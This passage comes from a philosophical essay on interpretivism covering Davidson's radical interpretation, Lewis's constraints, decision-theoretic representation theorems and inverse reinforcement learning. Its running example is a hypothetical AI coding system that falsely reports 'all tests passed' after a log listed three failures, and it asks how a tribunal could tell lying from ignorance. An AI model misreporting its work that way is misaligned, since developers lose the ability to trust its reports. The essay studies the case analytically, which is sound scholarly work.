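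The evidence for such a theory consists of facts about which sentences someone holds true, and when. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson calls holding a sentence true "the vector of two forces". A German who holds "Es regnet" true does so partly because of what the words mean to him and partly because of what he believes about the weather. An interpreter who knew either of these could work out the other, but she starts knowing neither. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Davidson proposed to escape this circle by holding one factor steady while studying the other. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly right and uses them to find out what his words mean.

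The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* sets out the method in enough detail to reconstruct it as a series of steps:

1. The interpreter records particular cases. For example, Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and it is raining near him at noon on Saturday.
2. After enough cases, she generalises that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining near him.
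3. She assumes that Kurt is usually right about the weather around him. She infers that "Es regnet", spoken by Kurt at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near him at that time.
4. She looks for words that recur in different sentences and works out what each contributes. This gives her truth conditions for sentences she has not yet heard.
5. She compares the results with what Kurt goes on to hold true. If they conflict, she can revise what she takes his words to mean, what she takes him to believe, or both.

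The third step applies the principle of charity. Without it, she would know when Kurt accepts the sentence but not whether it is about rain. The sentence might mean that the sun is shining, and Kurt might be wrong every time he accepts it.

Byrne doubts that the interpreter is entitled to start from which sentences a speaker holds true. Davidson wanted to show how anyone could discover beliefs and meanings from public evidence, but holding a sentence true is itself a psychological state, and it is not obvious why the interpreter may start from that but not from beliefs. Davidson's defence was that someone can know that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true without knowing what the sentence means or which belief it expresses.

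That defence is less helpful when a speaker may be lying. The coding system wrote "all tests passed", but people sometimes write sentences they do not hold true. If investigators list this sentence as held true, they have assumed that the system wasn't lying. If they list "three tests failed" instead, they have more or less assumed that it believed three tests had failed. A tribunal would therefore need to use the rest of the system's conduct to establish which sentences it held true. David Lewis's 1974 reply gave the interpreter a wider starting point, which Chalmers describes as all the physical facts about the person.

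### A worked example

Suppose that Ines moves to a remote village and tries to understand a farmer, Oro, whose language she has never heard. She knows when he is accepting or rejecting a sentence. Over a few weeks she notices a pattern:

| Sentence | When Oro holds it true |
|---|---|
| "Talo miru" | When his dog is asleep |
| "Talo seki" | When his dog is eating |
| "Nuva miru" | When his cat is asleep |

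Ines assumes that Oro can usually tell what his own animals are doing, so she takes the conditions in the second column to be the truth conditions of the sentences. The simplest theory that produces them is that "talo" refers to the dog and "nuva" to the cat, while "miru" is true of whatever is asleep and "seki" of whatever is eating. On this theory, "Nuva seki", which she has never heard, is true if and only if the cat is eating. The next morning, when the cat is at its bowl, she asks "Nuva seki?" and Oro agrees.

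A week later, Oro looks across a field at the dog, which is lying dead beside the road, and says "Talo miru". According to Ines's theory, he has said that the dog is asleep, which is false. She could decide that "miru" means "lying still", which would make all his sentences true. But anyone might mistake a dead dog for a sleeping one from that distance. Davidson's method allows for errors that the interpreter can explain, so Ines has no reason to change her theory yet.

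Then Oro walks over, examines the dog, and still accepts "Talo miru", so poor eyesight can't explain his answer. Ines goes back to "lying still" and tests it on the cat, which is lying motionless on a wall, awake and watching a bird. Oro rejects "Nuva miru", so this translation fails. Ines now has to choose between giving the word an odd meaning and attributing an odd belief to Oro. Perhaps "miru" is true of anything that is asleep or dead, and Oro has made no mistake. Or perhaps it means "asleep", and he believes that the dead are sleeping.

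Much more of Oro's life now becomes relevant. The odd meaning becomes more plausible if he buries the dog and gives away its bowl, and the odd belief does if he leaves food beside the grave for when the dog wakes up. This illustrates holism about belief and meaning, the view that an interpreter cannot settle what one sentence means, or whether someone has one belief, without relying on many other sentences and beliefs.

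In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But Davidson thinks that if your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more plausible that he uses "yawl" differently from you. People reinterpret each other's words like this all the time, usually without noticing.

Sometimes neither of two interpretations is better. Davidson discussed a speaker who uses "blue" for emeralds and other things that most people call green. An interpreter can take her to mean green by "blue" and to have true beliefs about emeralds, or to mean blue and to have false ones. Davidson thought that nothing could settle which is right, and that either would do if the interpreter used it consistently. Unlike Quine, he did not conclude that there are no facts about meaning. He compared the two interpretations to the Fahrenheit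 and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. On this view, the facts are in the structure that all the equally good interpretations share.

The comparison is reassuring about a theory as a whole, but less so about a single belief. "212 degrees Fahrenheit" and "100 degrees Celsius" both correctly describe the same boiling water. But the woman either believes that emeralds are blue or doesn't, and the two interpretations give opposite answers. If two equally good interpretations of the coding system differed on whether it believed that three tests had failed, a tribunal could not report both answers. It would have to say that there was no fact of the matter, or decide the case on something the interpretations shared.

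Often, though, more evidence will help. An advocate might suggest that by "passed" the system meant only "finished running", which would make its report true. That would be hard to maintain if, earlier in the session, the system had written "two tests failed" about tests that ran to the end.

### Agreement, consistency and humanity

The principle of charity combines several demands. One is that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other and with the person's desires and actions. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, notes that Davidson later called this demand the principle of coherence. Ines relied on it when she treated the food beside the grave as a sign that Oro expected the dog to wake up. Without some such connection between belief and action, the food would not be evidence of what Oro believed.

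Davidson also wanted interpreters to assume that speakers are mostly right about the world, which he later called the principle of correspondence. Ludwig finds different versions of this principle in Davidson's work. In some, the speaker must mostly agree with the interpreter. In others, most of the sentences he holds true, or most of his beliefs, must be true, especially his beliefs about his surroundings. Agreement and truth are easy to confuse because everyone thinks their own beliefs are true. But if Ines wrongly believes that a local mushroom is harmless, the demand for agreement favours attributing the same mistake to Oro, while the demand for truth does not.

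Ludwig thinks only the version about beliefs gets the interpreter out of her circle. If Ines knows only that Oro's sentences are mostly true, she knows neither what they mean nor what he believes. But if his beliefs about nearby things are mostly true, then a belief he regularly forms when the dog is asleep is probably the belief that it is asleep. She can use that to interpret the sentence.

Richard Grandy thought that charity could lead interpreters astray if they simply tried to make people right. In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), he imagined that Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of Paul is not a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. The only person with a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter could take Paul's remark to express a true belief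 about the man in the garden, but couldn't then explain how Paul came to have that belief. It makes more sense to say that Paul is wrong about the man drinking water.

Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, on which the interpreter should make the connections between someone's beliefs, desires and surroundings as similar to our own as possible. She should therefore attribute errors that would be intelligible in that person's position, but not knowledge they had no way to get. Byrne, drawing on Simon Blackburn, says that charity maximises truth while humanity maximises intelligibility. Davidson is closer to Grandy than this contrast suggests, because he always left room for explicable error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is misleading to describe his interpreter as maximising agreement, since she should attribute a belief she thinks false if her other knowledge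 of the speaker makes this more reasonable.

The principle of humanity seems the better rule for Oro and Paul, because Ines and the other guests know how things look from across a field or a crowded room. It is harder to apply to an AI system. A person who had just read a log with three failures would be very unlikely to believe that every test had passed, so under this principle, that person's false report would probably be a lie. But a coding system may make mistakes that no person would. Investigators would need to know which errors are common in similar systems before they could say which beliefs were intelligible in its position.

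### Whether charity is a condition of having beliefs

Davidson held that charity is unavoidable, not just good advice. In the 1974 paper he wrote that "Charity is forced on us" if we want to understand others, because until an interpreter has matched up a good range of sentences, there are no mistakes for her to find. He also thought that charity reflects what it is to have beliefs and speak a language, so no creature could have mostly irrational or mostly false beliefs. The arguments against mostly irrational beliefs are quite different from those against mostly false ones.

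Ludwig defends the half about rationality by first observing that nobody has just one belief. We would not say that a woman believes there is a gun in the desk drawer unless she also believed that guns fire bullets, that drawers open, that a desk is bigger than its drawer, and so on. This seems right, although she could probably lack any one of these other beliefs and still believe the gun is there. Ludwig then points out that seeing a movement as an action means seeing it as reasonable given the person's beliefs and desires. For example, a man steps on the brake because he wants to stop the car and thinks this will do it.

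Given only these observations, a believer needs to be just a little rational. Ludwig admits that they leave room for someone who has many inconsistent beliefs and mostly reasons badly. To argue that a believer must be largely rational, he asks us to imagine making someone more incoherent one step at a time. The man wants to stop the car and believes the brake will stop it, but he turns on the radio. He says he is thirsty and pours his water on the floor. As such cases multiply, we become less sure that he has any beliefs or desires, though there is no precise point at which he stops having them.

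This argument shows something about when we are willing to attribute beliefs, but its conclusion is about when beliefs exist. Ludwig closes the gap by saying that beliefs in a hopelessly incoherent creature would be idle, because the point of the concept of belief is to make sense of what creatures do. An interpretivist will find this convincing, but a representationalist could reply that the man may still have inner states that represent the brake and the water, and that damage elsewhere in his brain keeps them from having their usual effects. If so, his beliefs are useless to someone watching him but may still explain a good deal to a neurologist. However, representationalists also require that a belief play the right role, so if the damage is bad enough, they too will have to say that he has no beliefs.

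The argument about truth is more ambitious. It can be set out like this:

1. Language is a means of communication, so other people must be able to find out what a speaker means from public evidence.
2. Therefore a radical interpreter could find out what any speaker means.
3. She could do so only if the speaker's beliefs about his surroundings were mostly true.
4. Therefore every speaker's beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true.

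The first claim is plausible, but Ludwig does not think the second follows from it. For language to be a means of communication, it seems enough that people with mostly true beliefs could interpret someone who believed similar things and could express similar thoughts. Not every interpreter has to be able to understand every speaker in all circumstances. Byrne also denies that the public nature of language guarantees that a radical interpreter would succeed.

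Ludwig compares the third claim to the assumption that nature follows general laws. We need that assumption to infer the future from the past, but as David Hume pointed out, our need for it does not prove it. Similarly, an interpreter may have to assume that a speaker is mostly right in order to begin, and the assumption may still be false. Traditionally, philosophers have thought that someone could be perfectly rational and almost completely wrong, for example if a demon systematically deceived them. Davidson must say that no speaker could be in that position, but if the argument fails at its second step, he has not ruled it out.

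Real interpreters also know more than Davidson's interpreter does. Ines knows that Oro has eyes like hers and gets hungry and tired, which helps her guess what he is likely to think. Ludwig suggests that such knowledge may be enough to interpret other people, even if the principle of correspondence has no justification of its own. Investigators of an AI system can't rely on having a similar body and life. They have to either learn how such systems work and where they go wrong, or fall back on assuming that the system is mostly right about its surroundings. If the dispute is about whether the system registered three failed tests, making that assumption comes close to presupposing the answer.

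Holism also led Davidson to claim that only creatures with language have beliefs. A dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak could believe that the cat went up the tree only if he had many other beliefs about cats and trees, and Davidson thought that we have no idea how to tell whether a dog has them. Only behaviour as rich as speech, he argued, could support such detailed attributions. Ludwig reports that Davidson did not regard this argument as conclusive. Its weak point is the claim that no behaviour without speech could be rich enough, and most philosophers think that animals do have beliefs. An AI system that writes fluent English would meet Davidson's language requirement, though he later set out further conditions for computers.

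### People who reason badly

People are often irrational, which seems to be a problem for the view that belief requires rationality. In a well-known task that Ludwig describes, students see four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an odd number on its other side, turning over as few cards as possible. Many turn over the E and the 5. The 5 is irrelevant, because the rule allows a consonant to have an odd number too. They should turn over the E and the 4, because a vowel on the back of the 4 would break the rule.

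The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an even simpler error in 1983. They described a fictional woman, Linda, who is thirty-one, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students at the University of British Columbia which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent of the students chose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

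Like Ines, anyone explaining this result has to attribute either an odd belief or an odd meaning to the students. Perhaps they took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, since a speaker who leaves feminism out might well be implying that. In that case their answer was reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first option to say that she is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement. The error became less common, but 57% of a new group still made it. Some of the students may also have used "probable" to mean something like a good fit with the description. So part of the apparent irrationality probably came from how the students understood the question, but it would be hard to explain all of it that way.

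Ludwig offers similar explanations for the cards. If a card sharp says "If it has this mark on the back, it's an ace", he normally implies that all the aces have the mark. Students who read the rule this way have a reason to turn over the 5. Others may have been inattentive, and people generally see their mistake when someone explains it.

His main reply holds even if the errors are real. To conclude that the students were wrong about Linda, the psychologists had to assume that the students had read the description, understood "bank teller" and "and", and were trying to answer the question. They also had to assume that the students would agree that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller, since otherwise it would be doubtful whether the students had understood the words at all. The psychologists could identify the error only because they could make sense of so much else about the students.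 Ludwig cites the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who compared concluding from such experiments that people are generally irrational to concluding that people can't see because their eyesight falls short of some superhuman standard.

The American philosopher Stephen Stich made a different objection to the rationality requirement in 1990. Following Christopher Cherniak, he argued that there is no set of inferences that every thinker must accept. He imagined people who find our easy inferences hard and our hard ones easy. Ludwig answers that such people need not have wildly inconsistent beliefs, so they would not be a counterexample even if they could exist. He also doubts that they could exist. They would need our concepts to make our hard inferences, and it is difficult to see how someone could have the concept "and" if she could not infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet".

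Ludwig's replies are good, but they succeed partly because "largely rational" is so vague. Nobody has said how much irrationality is too much, so experiments with ordinary students are unlikely to refute the requirement. The replies also imply that charity does not by itself settle whether someone holds a particular belief, since a person can be rational in most respects and still get the Linda problem wrong. A tribunal therefore could not argue that the coding system must have known of the failures because a rational system would have taken in the contents of its log. Nor could it argue that the system cannot have known because a rational system would not have sent a report that the developers could so easily check.

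## Solving for beliefs and desires from choices, 1974 to 2020

Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences a speaker holds true, so she has trouble with anyone who may be lying. In *Radical Interpretation*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1974) gave the interpreter much more to start from. He imagined a man named Karl, about whom we know every physical fact but no mental ones. We know how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in his brain is doing, what has happened to him since birth, and how all of this would have gone in other circumstances. The task is to solve for his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences.

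### Lewis's constraints

Many sets of beliefs and desires would be compatible with Karl's movements if anything were allowed. Lewis thought that common sense rules most of them out. It contains a rough theory of persons, made up of platitudes about how beliefs, desires and meanings relate to each other, to what people perceive and to what they do. He turned these platitudes into six constraints, adding that some might be redundant and that he might have missed others:

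- Charity: Karl believes and wants roughly what we would have believed and wanted with his history.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects the same from the people he talks to.
- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
- Manifestation: the sentences he could be brought to utter normally express his beliefs, unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy.
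- Triangle: he has the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in our language or in his.

The charity constraint resembles Grandy's principle of humanity, but Lewis stated it more exactly. It requires that some common method of learning from experience would lead from our experience to our beliefs and from Karl's experience to his. Some common set of basic values must also lead to our desires given our beliefs, and to Karl's desires given his. Lewis wanted only an approximate match, since upbringing can also change how someone reasons and what they like, such as whether they enjoy raw eel.

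Lewis thought that Davidson paid too much attention to speech and too little to other conduct. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour to explain, and then to assign meanings to Karl's sentences. This approach would suit the coding system. Investigators would ask which beliefs and desires make sense of everything it did, including writing "all tests passed", without first having to decide whether it held that sentence true.

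### Whether Lewis was an interpretivist

Lewis differs from Davidson in two ways that matter to the tribunal. His evidence includes what is inside Karl's head, while Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour and its surroundings. Lewis was also asking what determines Karl's beliefs ("how do the facts determine these facts?"), not how anyone could find out what they are. He used an imaginary knower who reasons from physics to psychology, but only to dramatise this question, and he said readers could do without her.

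For this reason Byrne says that Lewis is "certainly not an interpretivist". Interpretivism as Byrne defines it needs an interpreter, because it matches the facts about belief to her verdicts, and Lewis's theory does not need one. However, *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson 2021) lists Lewis's paper among the classic statements of interpretivism. The disagreement is partly about what the word means. If interpretivism only means that having a belief consists in being correctly interpretable as having it, Lewis seems to qualify. He wrote in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that the best scheme of interpretation is "ipso facto correct". On this view, to believe something is for the best scheme to assign you that belief.

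But in the same postscripts Lewis described beliefs as in the head, fixed by brain states and their causal roles, which is close to representationalism. He also held that the best scheme covers a whole kind of creature, so it can assign Karl a belief that the best interpretation of Karl alone would leave out. He compared this to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. Suppose that in this model a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17, but one calculator has a factory defect that stops the state from doing its usual job. Lewis thought we would still be right to say that the defective calculator, when in that state, has the number in its register.

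A tribunal that followed Lewis would therefore have to consider other systems, as well as inner states wherever they bear on his constraints. If a pattern of activations in thousands of copies of the coding system amounted to believing that tests had failed, the same pattern might amount to that belief in one copy where something had blocked its usual effects. It is not obvious whether all copies of the model would belong to the same kind, or only those working inside the same coding tool. Lewis accepted that when nothing settles which kind to use, and the choice makes a difference, what the subject believes is to that extent indeterminate.

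### Measuring belief by choice

Lewis hoped to make the rationalization constraint mathematical. He used expected utility theory, which describes how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty. The agent has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in each possible state of the world, and a utility for each outcome, which measures how much the agent values it. To find an option's expected utility, we multiply the credence in each state by the utility of the outcome the option would produce in that state, and add up the results. A rational agent chooses an option with the highest expected utility.

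In 1926 the English philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed running this calculation backwards to measure belief. Suppose that Ada prefers tea to coffee and doesn't care how a certain coin lands. We let her choose between getting tea if it lands heads and coffee if it lands tails, or the reverse, and she is indifferent. If she thought one side likelier, she would want the tea to go with that side. So her credence in heads is apparently one half. Ramsey could use that credence to measure how much she values other things, and then use those values to measure her other credences.

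Later theorists developed this into representation theorems. If an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, such as preferring A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, then there are credences and utilities on which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. This result appeals to interpretivists because choices are much easier to observe than beliefs. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that both Lewis and Davidson need something like it as a starting point.

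In later work, Davidson answered the worry raised earlier that his interpreter has no right to start from the sentences a speaker holds true. He had her start instead from which sentences the speaker would prefer to be true. She first uses the pattern of these preferences to identify an expression that means "not both", and uses it to define the other logical words. She then applies a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey to work out how strongly the speaker believes each sentence. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find it puzzling how she could tell whether someone picks a sentence because they think it is true or because they want it to be.

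### Different credences behind the same choices

Ramsey's test assumes that the difference between tea and coffee matters equally to Ada however the coin lands. If it mattered four times as much after tails, she would be indifferent between the offers at a credence of 0.8 in heads, since 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4. An observer can therefore infer only the product of credence and value from her choices.

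Suppose that investigators rerun the coding system up to the point where it has received its log, and offer it choices about extra computing time. It can have some minutes if the tests failed, or some other number of minutes if they passed. It turns out to be indifferent between one minute if they failed and four minutes if they passed. At least three readings fit:

| Reading | Credence that tests failed | Value of a minute if they failed | Value of a minute if they passed | Products |
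|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Nearly certain | 0.99 | about 0.81 | 20 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

On the confident reading, the system thinks the tests probably failed and values a minute of computing time equally either way. On the undecided reading, it has no idea whether they failed, but values computing time four times as much if there are faults to repair. Probability times utility comes out the same on both readings, so every offer of this kind has the same expected utility. For any credence strictly between 0 and 1, there are utilities that produce the same choices.

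This is a serious problem for a finding that needs high confidence. Suppose the tribunal holds that the system believed the tests had failed only if its credence was at least 0.75. The system then had the belief on the confident reading and lacked it on the undecided one, although both readings predict all of these choices. Lowering the standard to 0.4 would not help, because another reading has a credence of 0.1.

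Investigators could not tell the two readings apart by giving the system new evidence. Suppose they show it a result from another check that is four times as likely if the tests failed as if they passed. On the confident reading, the odds of failure rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, so the system should now be indifferent between one minute if the tests failed and sixteen if they passed. On the undecided reading, the odds rise from even to 4 to 1, but a minute is still worth four times as much if the tests failed, so the system should also be willing to trade at sixteen to one.

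They could ask the system how likely it is that the tests failed. Under the manifestation constraint, its answer counts as good evidence unless it has a reason to deceive. The tribunal is trying to establish, among other things, whether it had such a reason.

### Attempts to make the credences unique

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing theorem for deriving beliefs and desires from choices has at least one of three faults: it doesn't settle what the agent believes, it sets conditions that no ordinary agent meets, or it relies on facts that an interpreter could not get from physics.

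Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis and Davidson both used, has the first fault. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine a woman, Karla, who considers two propositions. One is that it will snow in London in December and she will have a successful career. The other replaces London with Copenhagen. She would welcome either, and she presumably thinks the Copenhagen proposition is likelier. But even if her preferences fit Jeffrey's theory perfectly, they are also compatible with her thinking the London one is likelier. The ambiguity would disappear if there were no limit to how desirable things could be for her, but it would be strange if only people with unlimited desires could have definite beliefs.

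Leonard Savage, an American statistician, obtained unique credences in 1954 by requiring more of the agent. In his theory, the agent must have preferences about acts that lead to the same consequence whatever happens, and each of these acts must be exactly as good as its consequence. This would exclude the undecided reading, on which a minute's value depends on how the tests went, but only by assumption. A minute of computing time may really be more useful when there are faults to repair. Many of the required acts are also impossible. A later version needs only two of them, but if Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she must still have a preference about an act whose consequence is the same whether that happens or humanity lasts another 200,000 years.

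Other theorists ask for more evidence. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions the agent is more confident in, but those are what an interpreter is trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning "if dinner is chicken, there will be white wine" to learning "if dinner is beef, there will be beer." We can offer her a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but it is hard to think of a choice that would reveal which conditional she prefers.

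These objections are convincing against anyone who wants to extract beliefs from preferences alone, but less so against Lewis, who had five other constraints. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that an interpreter cannot start by applying Lewis's charity constraint, since she would first need to know what Karla believed before getting her evidence and what that evidence means to Karla. That would be a problem for an interpreter who has to work step by step, but Lewis also described a method of trying every complete set of beliefs, desires and meanings and keeping those that best fit all the constraints together. This would be hopeless in practice, but he was not looking for a practical method.

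An interpretivist might also reply that the confident and undecided readings describe the same state in different terms, as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperature. This is true of some such pairs of readings. Elliott, in *Realism and representations in decision theory*, develops an account of when two descriptions say the same thing, even if they assign very different credences. But he concludes that not all descriptions that yield the same preferences are psychologically equivalent. The confident and undecided readings seem to differ in substance, since we would expect a system that thinks the tests probably failed to be in a different state from one that has no idea whether they did.

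Economists have the same problem when they estimate what people want from a series of their choices. So do computer scientists working on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns a person's goals by watching them. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and count how many numbers the choices supply and how many an investigator needs. By their formula, if an agent can be in ten situations and has two possible actions in each, its choices supply 10 numbers, but an investigator needs 211 to describe its goals, its beliefs about what each action leads to and its patience.

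Researchers add assumptions to separate beliefs from desires. One study of professional tennis players assumed that servers care only about winning the game. With some further restrictions, it could then use the directions of their serves to estimate how they thought each direction affected their chances. Many economists instead assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which they call rational expectations. A tribunal could not use this very strong form of charity, because it would be assuming that the system was right about the tests. Treating the system's goals as known is more promising, since its developers know what they rewarded in training. But the system may not have acquired the goal they meant to reward.

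### Goals and errors

The discussion so far has assumed a rational agent, but real people and machines make mistakes, and the interpreter has to decide which of their actions were mistakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under several standard assumptions about how goals lead to behaviour, and how far such assumptions can be wrong before the method fails. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an interpreter could learn without any such assumption.

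They divide an agent into a reward function, which specifies its goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and all its failings, including its false beliefs. They then suppose that the interpreter already knows what the agent would do in every situation (its policy), so more observation could not help her.

Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. This theorem is not very worrying by itself, since scientists often find that silly hypotheses fit their data, and they can usually dismiss them as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that silly hypotheses about an agent's planner and reward function can't be dismissed this way.

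They measure the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit the agent also generate its policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. But three absurd pairs are hardly any longer. In terms of the coding system, they are:

1. The system has no goals, and would have done the same things whatever its goals were.
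2. At every step, its only goal is to do exactly what it does, and it always succeeds.
3. At every step, its only goal is to avoid doing what it does, and it always fails.

Each of these adds only a few lines to a description of the policy, so each is close to the simplest possible hypothesis. We also can't use simplicity to tell an agent's goals from their opposites. Suppose the system wants to report accurately but sometimes misreads logs. If we reverse both its goals and how its planner responds to goals, we get a system that wants to report inaccurately but plans so badly that it behaves in exactly the same way. The second description is about as long as the first.

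Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that the hypothesis we would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that a reasonable account of human error must be very detailed. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is wrong, the reasonable hypothesis and the absurd ones would still be tied on simplicity.

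The result most damages the view that an agent's dispositions, together with a preference for simple explanations, are enough to fix its beliefs and goals. Lewis could reply that he never relied on simplicity alone. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, and infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn by observation. They call these normative assumptions, and Lewis's charity constraint looks like one. Lewis also allows evidence about how a system works inside, which is missing from their setting and can differ between two systems with the same policy. If investigators found one component that tracked the results of tests and another that ranked possible reports, this would count against the hypothesis that the system has no goals. They would still need a principle to justify calling the first component a belief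 and the second a desire.

### Natural properties and reasonable agents

Lewis proposed in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others, and that natural properties are better candidates for what people think and talk about. Being a tiger is more natural than being an animal that looks like a tiger from a distance. If two interpretations otherwise fit equally well, the one that uses the more natural properties is correct.

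The proposal deals well with a problem that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam had raised. Ines took "Talo miru" to mean that Oro's dog was asleep. Suppose instead that "talo" refers to the cat and "nuva" to the dog, while "miru" is true of either animal when the other is asleep, and "seki" is true of either when the other is eating. Then "Talo miru" is still true exactly when the dog is asleep, and all Oro's other sentences about his pets also keep their truth conditions. Lewis can say that this theory is wrong because being asleep is a more natural property than living with an animal that is asleep.

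Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that naturalness does not help with credences. The confident and undecided readings concern the same proposition, that the tests failed, and a credence of 0.8 is no more natural than one of 0.5. A defender could say that it is more natural for a minute to be worth the same whether or not the tests failed. But if the system needs time for repairs, it could sensibly value a minute more when the tests have failed, so a preference for equal values might pick the wrong reading.

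In work published in 2018 and 2020, the British philosopher J. Robert G. Williams holds instead that the correct interpretation makes the agent as substantively rational as possible. An agent is structurally rational if its attitudes fit together, and substantively rational if it also responds well to reasons, for example by believing what its evidence supports. Williams had earlier shown why structural rationality is not enough. A woman's choices might be compatible with a "bubble interpretation", on which she thinks almost nothing happens outside her immediate surroundings and doesn't care if it does. She could be perfectly coherent on this interpretation, but she would be ignoring most of her evidence.

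This approach can also help with the coding system. The undecided reading makes sense because time is useful for repairs, so investigators could tell the system that it may spend the extra minutes only on an unrelated task. If it is undecided and responds to reasons, a minute should now be worth the same to it either way, and it should no longer accept a ratio of one to four. If it is confident, the ratio should not change. Coherence alone would not justify this test, because a coherent agent can value minutes for no reason.

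Hattiangadi has objected that Williams's account still leaves an agent's beliefs and desires underdetermined. This can happen, for example, when an interpretation that gives the agent reasonable beliefs also gives it unreasonable desires. The log listed three failures, so a reasonable system would be nearly certain that the tests had failed. But if we interpret the system as nearly certain, we must also say that it values a minute about 25 times as much when there is nothing to repair, which is a bizarre desire. If we interpret it as undecided, its desires are sensible but it has paid too little attention to the log. Williams would need a way to weigh the bizarre desire against the inattention.

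The same conflict arises over the false report itself. Either the system failed to take in the contents of its log, or it told the developers something it believed to be false. Unless the rest of its conduct favours one of these explanations, an interpreter told to make the system out to be as reasonable as possible cannot tell which to accept.

### What is true when interpretations tie

Lewis accepted that sometimes no interpretation of someone's beliefs and desires satisfies all the constraints, and several are equally good compromises. He gave the example of a compulsive thief whose desires are confused. But he refused to believe that two conflicting interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. He wrote that if anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, they would have proved that we had not yet found all the constraints.

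Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it would be foolhardy to count on finding a missing constraint, at least in a better decision theory. They assume that there is a fact about which snowfall Karla thinks is more likely. If the physical facts and all the constraints leave that open, the theory has, on their view, failed to explain what her belief consists in. An interpretivist who has no more constraints to add could instead deny that there is any such fact. This position is consistent, but it becomes harder to accept as ties become more common. It is much easier to believe that a compulsive thief has no definite desires than that most people have no definite opinions about the weather.

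Where ties remain, Lewis suggested in 1983 that we may attribute to Karl only what all the best interpretations agree on. An attribution is then determinately true if every best interpretation includes it, determinately false if none does, and otherwise indeterminate. So indeterminacy about some of Karl's attitudes need not spread to all of them. If the best interpretations of the coding system gave it credences between 0.9 and 0.99 that tests had failed, there would be no fact about its exact credence, but it would still be determinately true that its credence was above 0.75. If the credences ranged from 0.5 to 0.99, it would be indeterminate whether its credence was above 0.75, and a tribunal that picked the interpretation it liked best would be wrong to report the result as a fact about the system.

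Lewis also mentioned a more daring option, on which Karl has every attitude that any of the best interpretations gives him. This would be a bad rule for a tribunal. If the system believed that the tests had failed on one of the best interpretations, and that they had passed on another, the tribunal would have to find that it believed both.

Two tribunals also could not both be right if they reached opposite findings about identical systems in identical circumstances. Byrne argues that when a belief is indeterminate, an ideal interpreter could not attribute it to only one of two physically identical people in identical surroundings, because she would have to say that it is indeterminate in both.

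Agreement between interpretations can also support a finding less specific than "it knew". Suppose that on some of the best interpretations the system had not taken in the failures, and on all the others it had taken them in but did not care whether it misled the developers. Then it is determinately true that the system was either ignorant or indifferent, though neither is determinately true on its own. A rule that made the company liable in either case would apply, but a rule that required knowledge would not.

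## The claim made exact and the cases against it, 1979 to 1998

Lewis could leave the interpreter out of his theory because he thought that the physical facts and his constraints fixed Karl's beliefs whether or not anybody worked them out. Dennett and Davidson gave the interpreter a larger role, and both held that a good enough interpreter could discover everything about a person's beliefs. Some critics described things that any interpreter would credit with beliefs although they seem to have none, and others described beliefs that even the best interpreter would miss.

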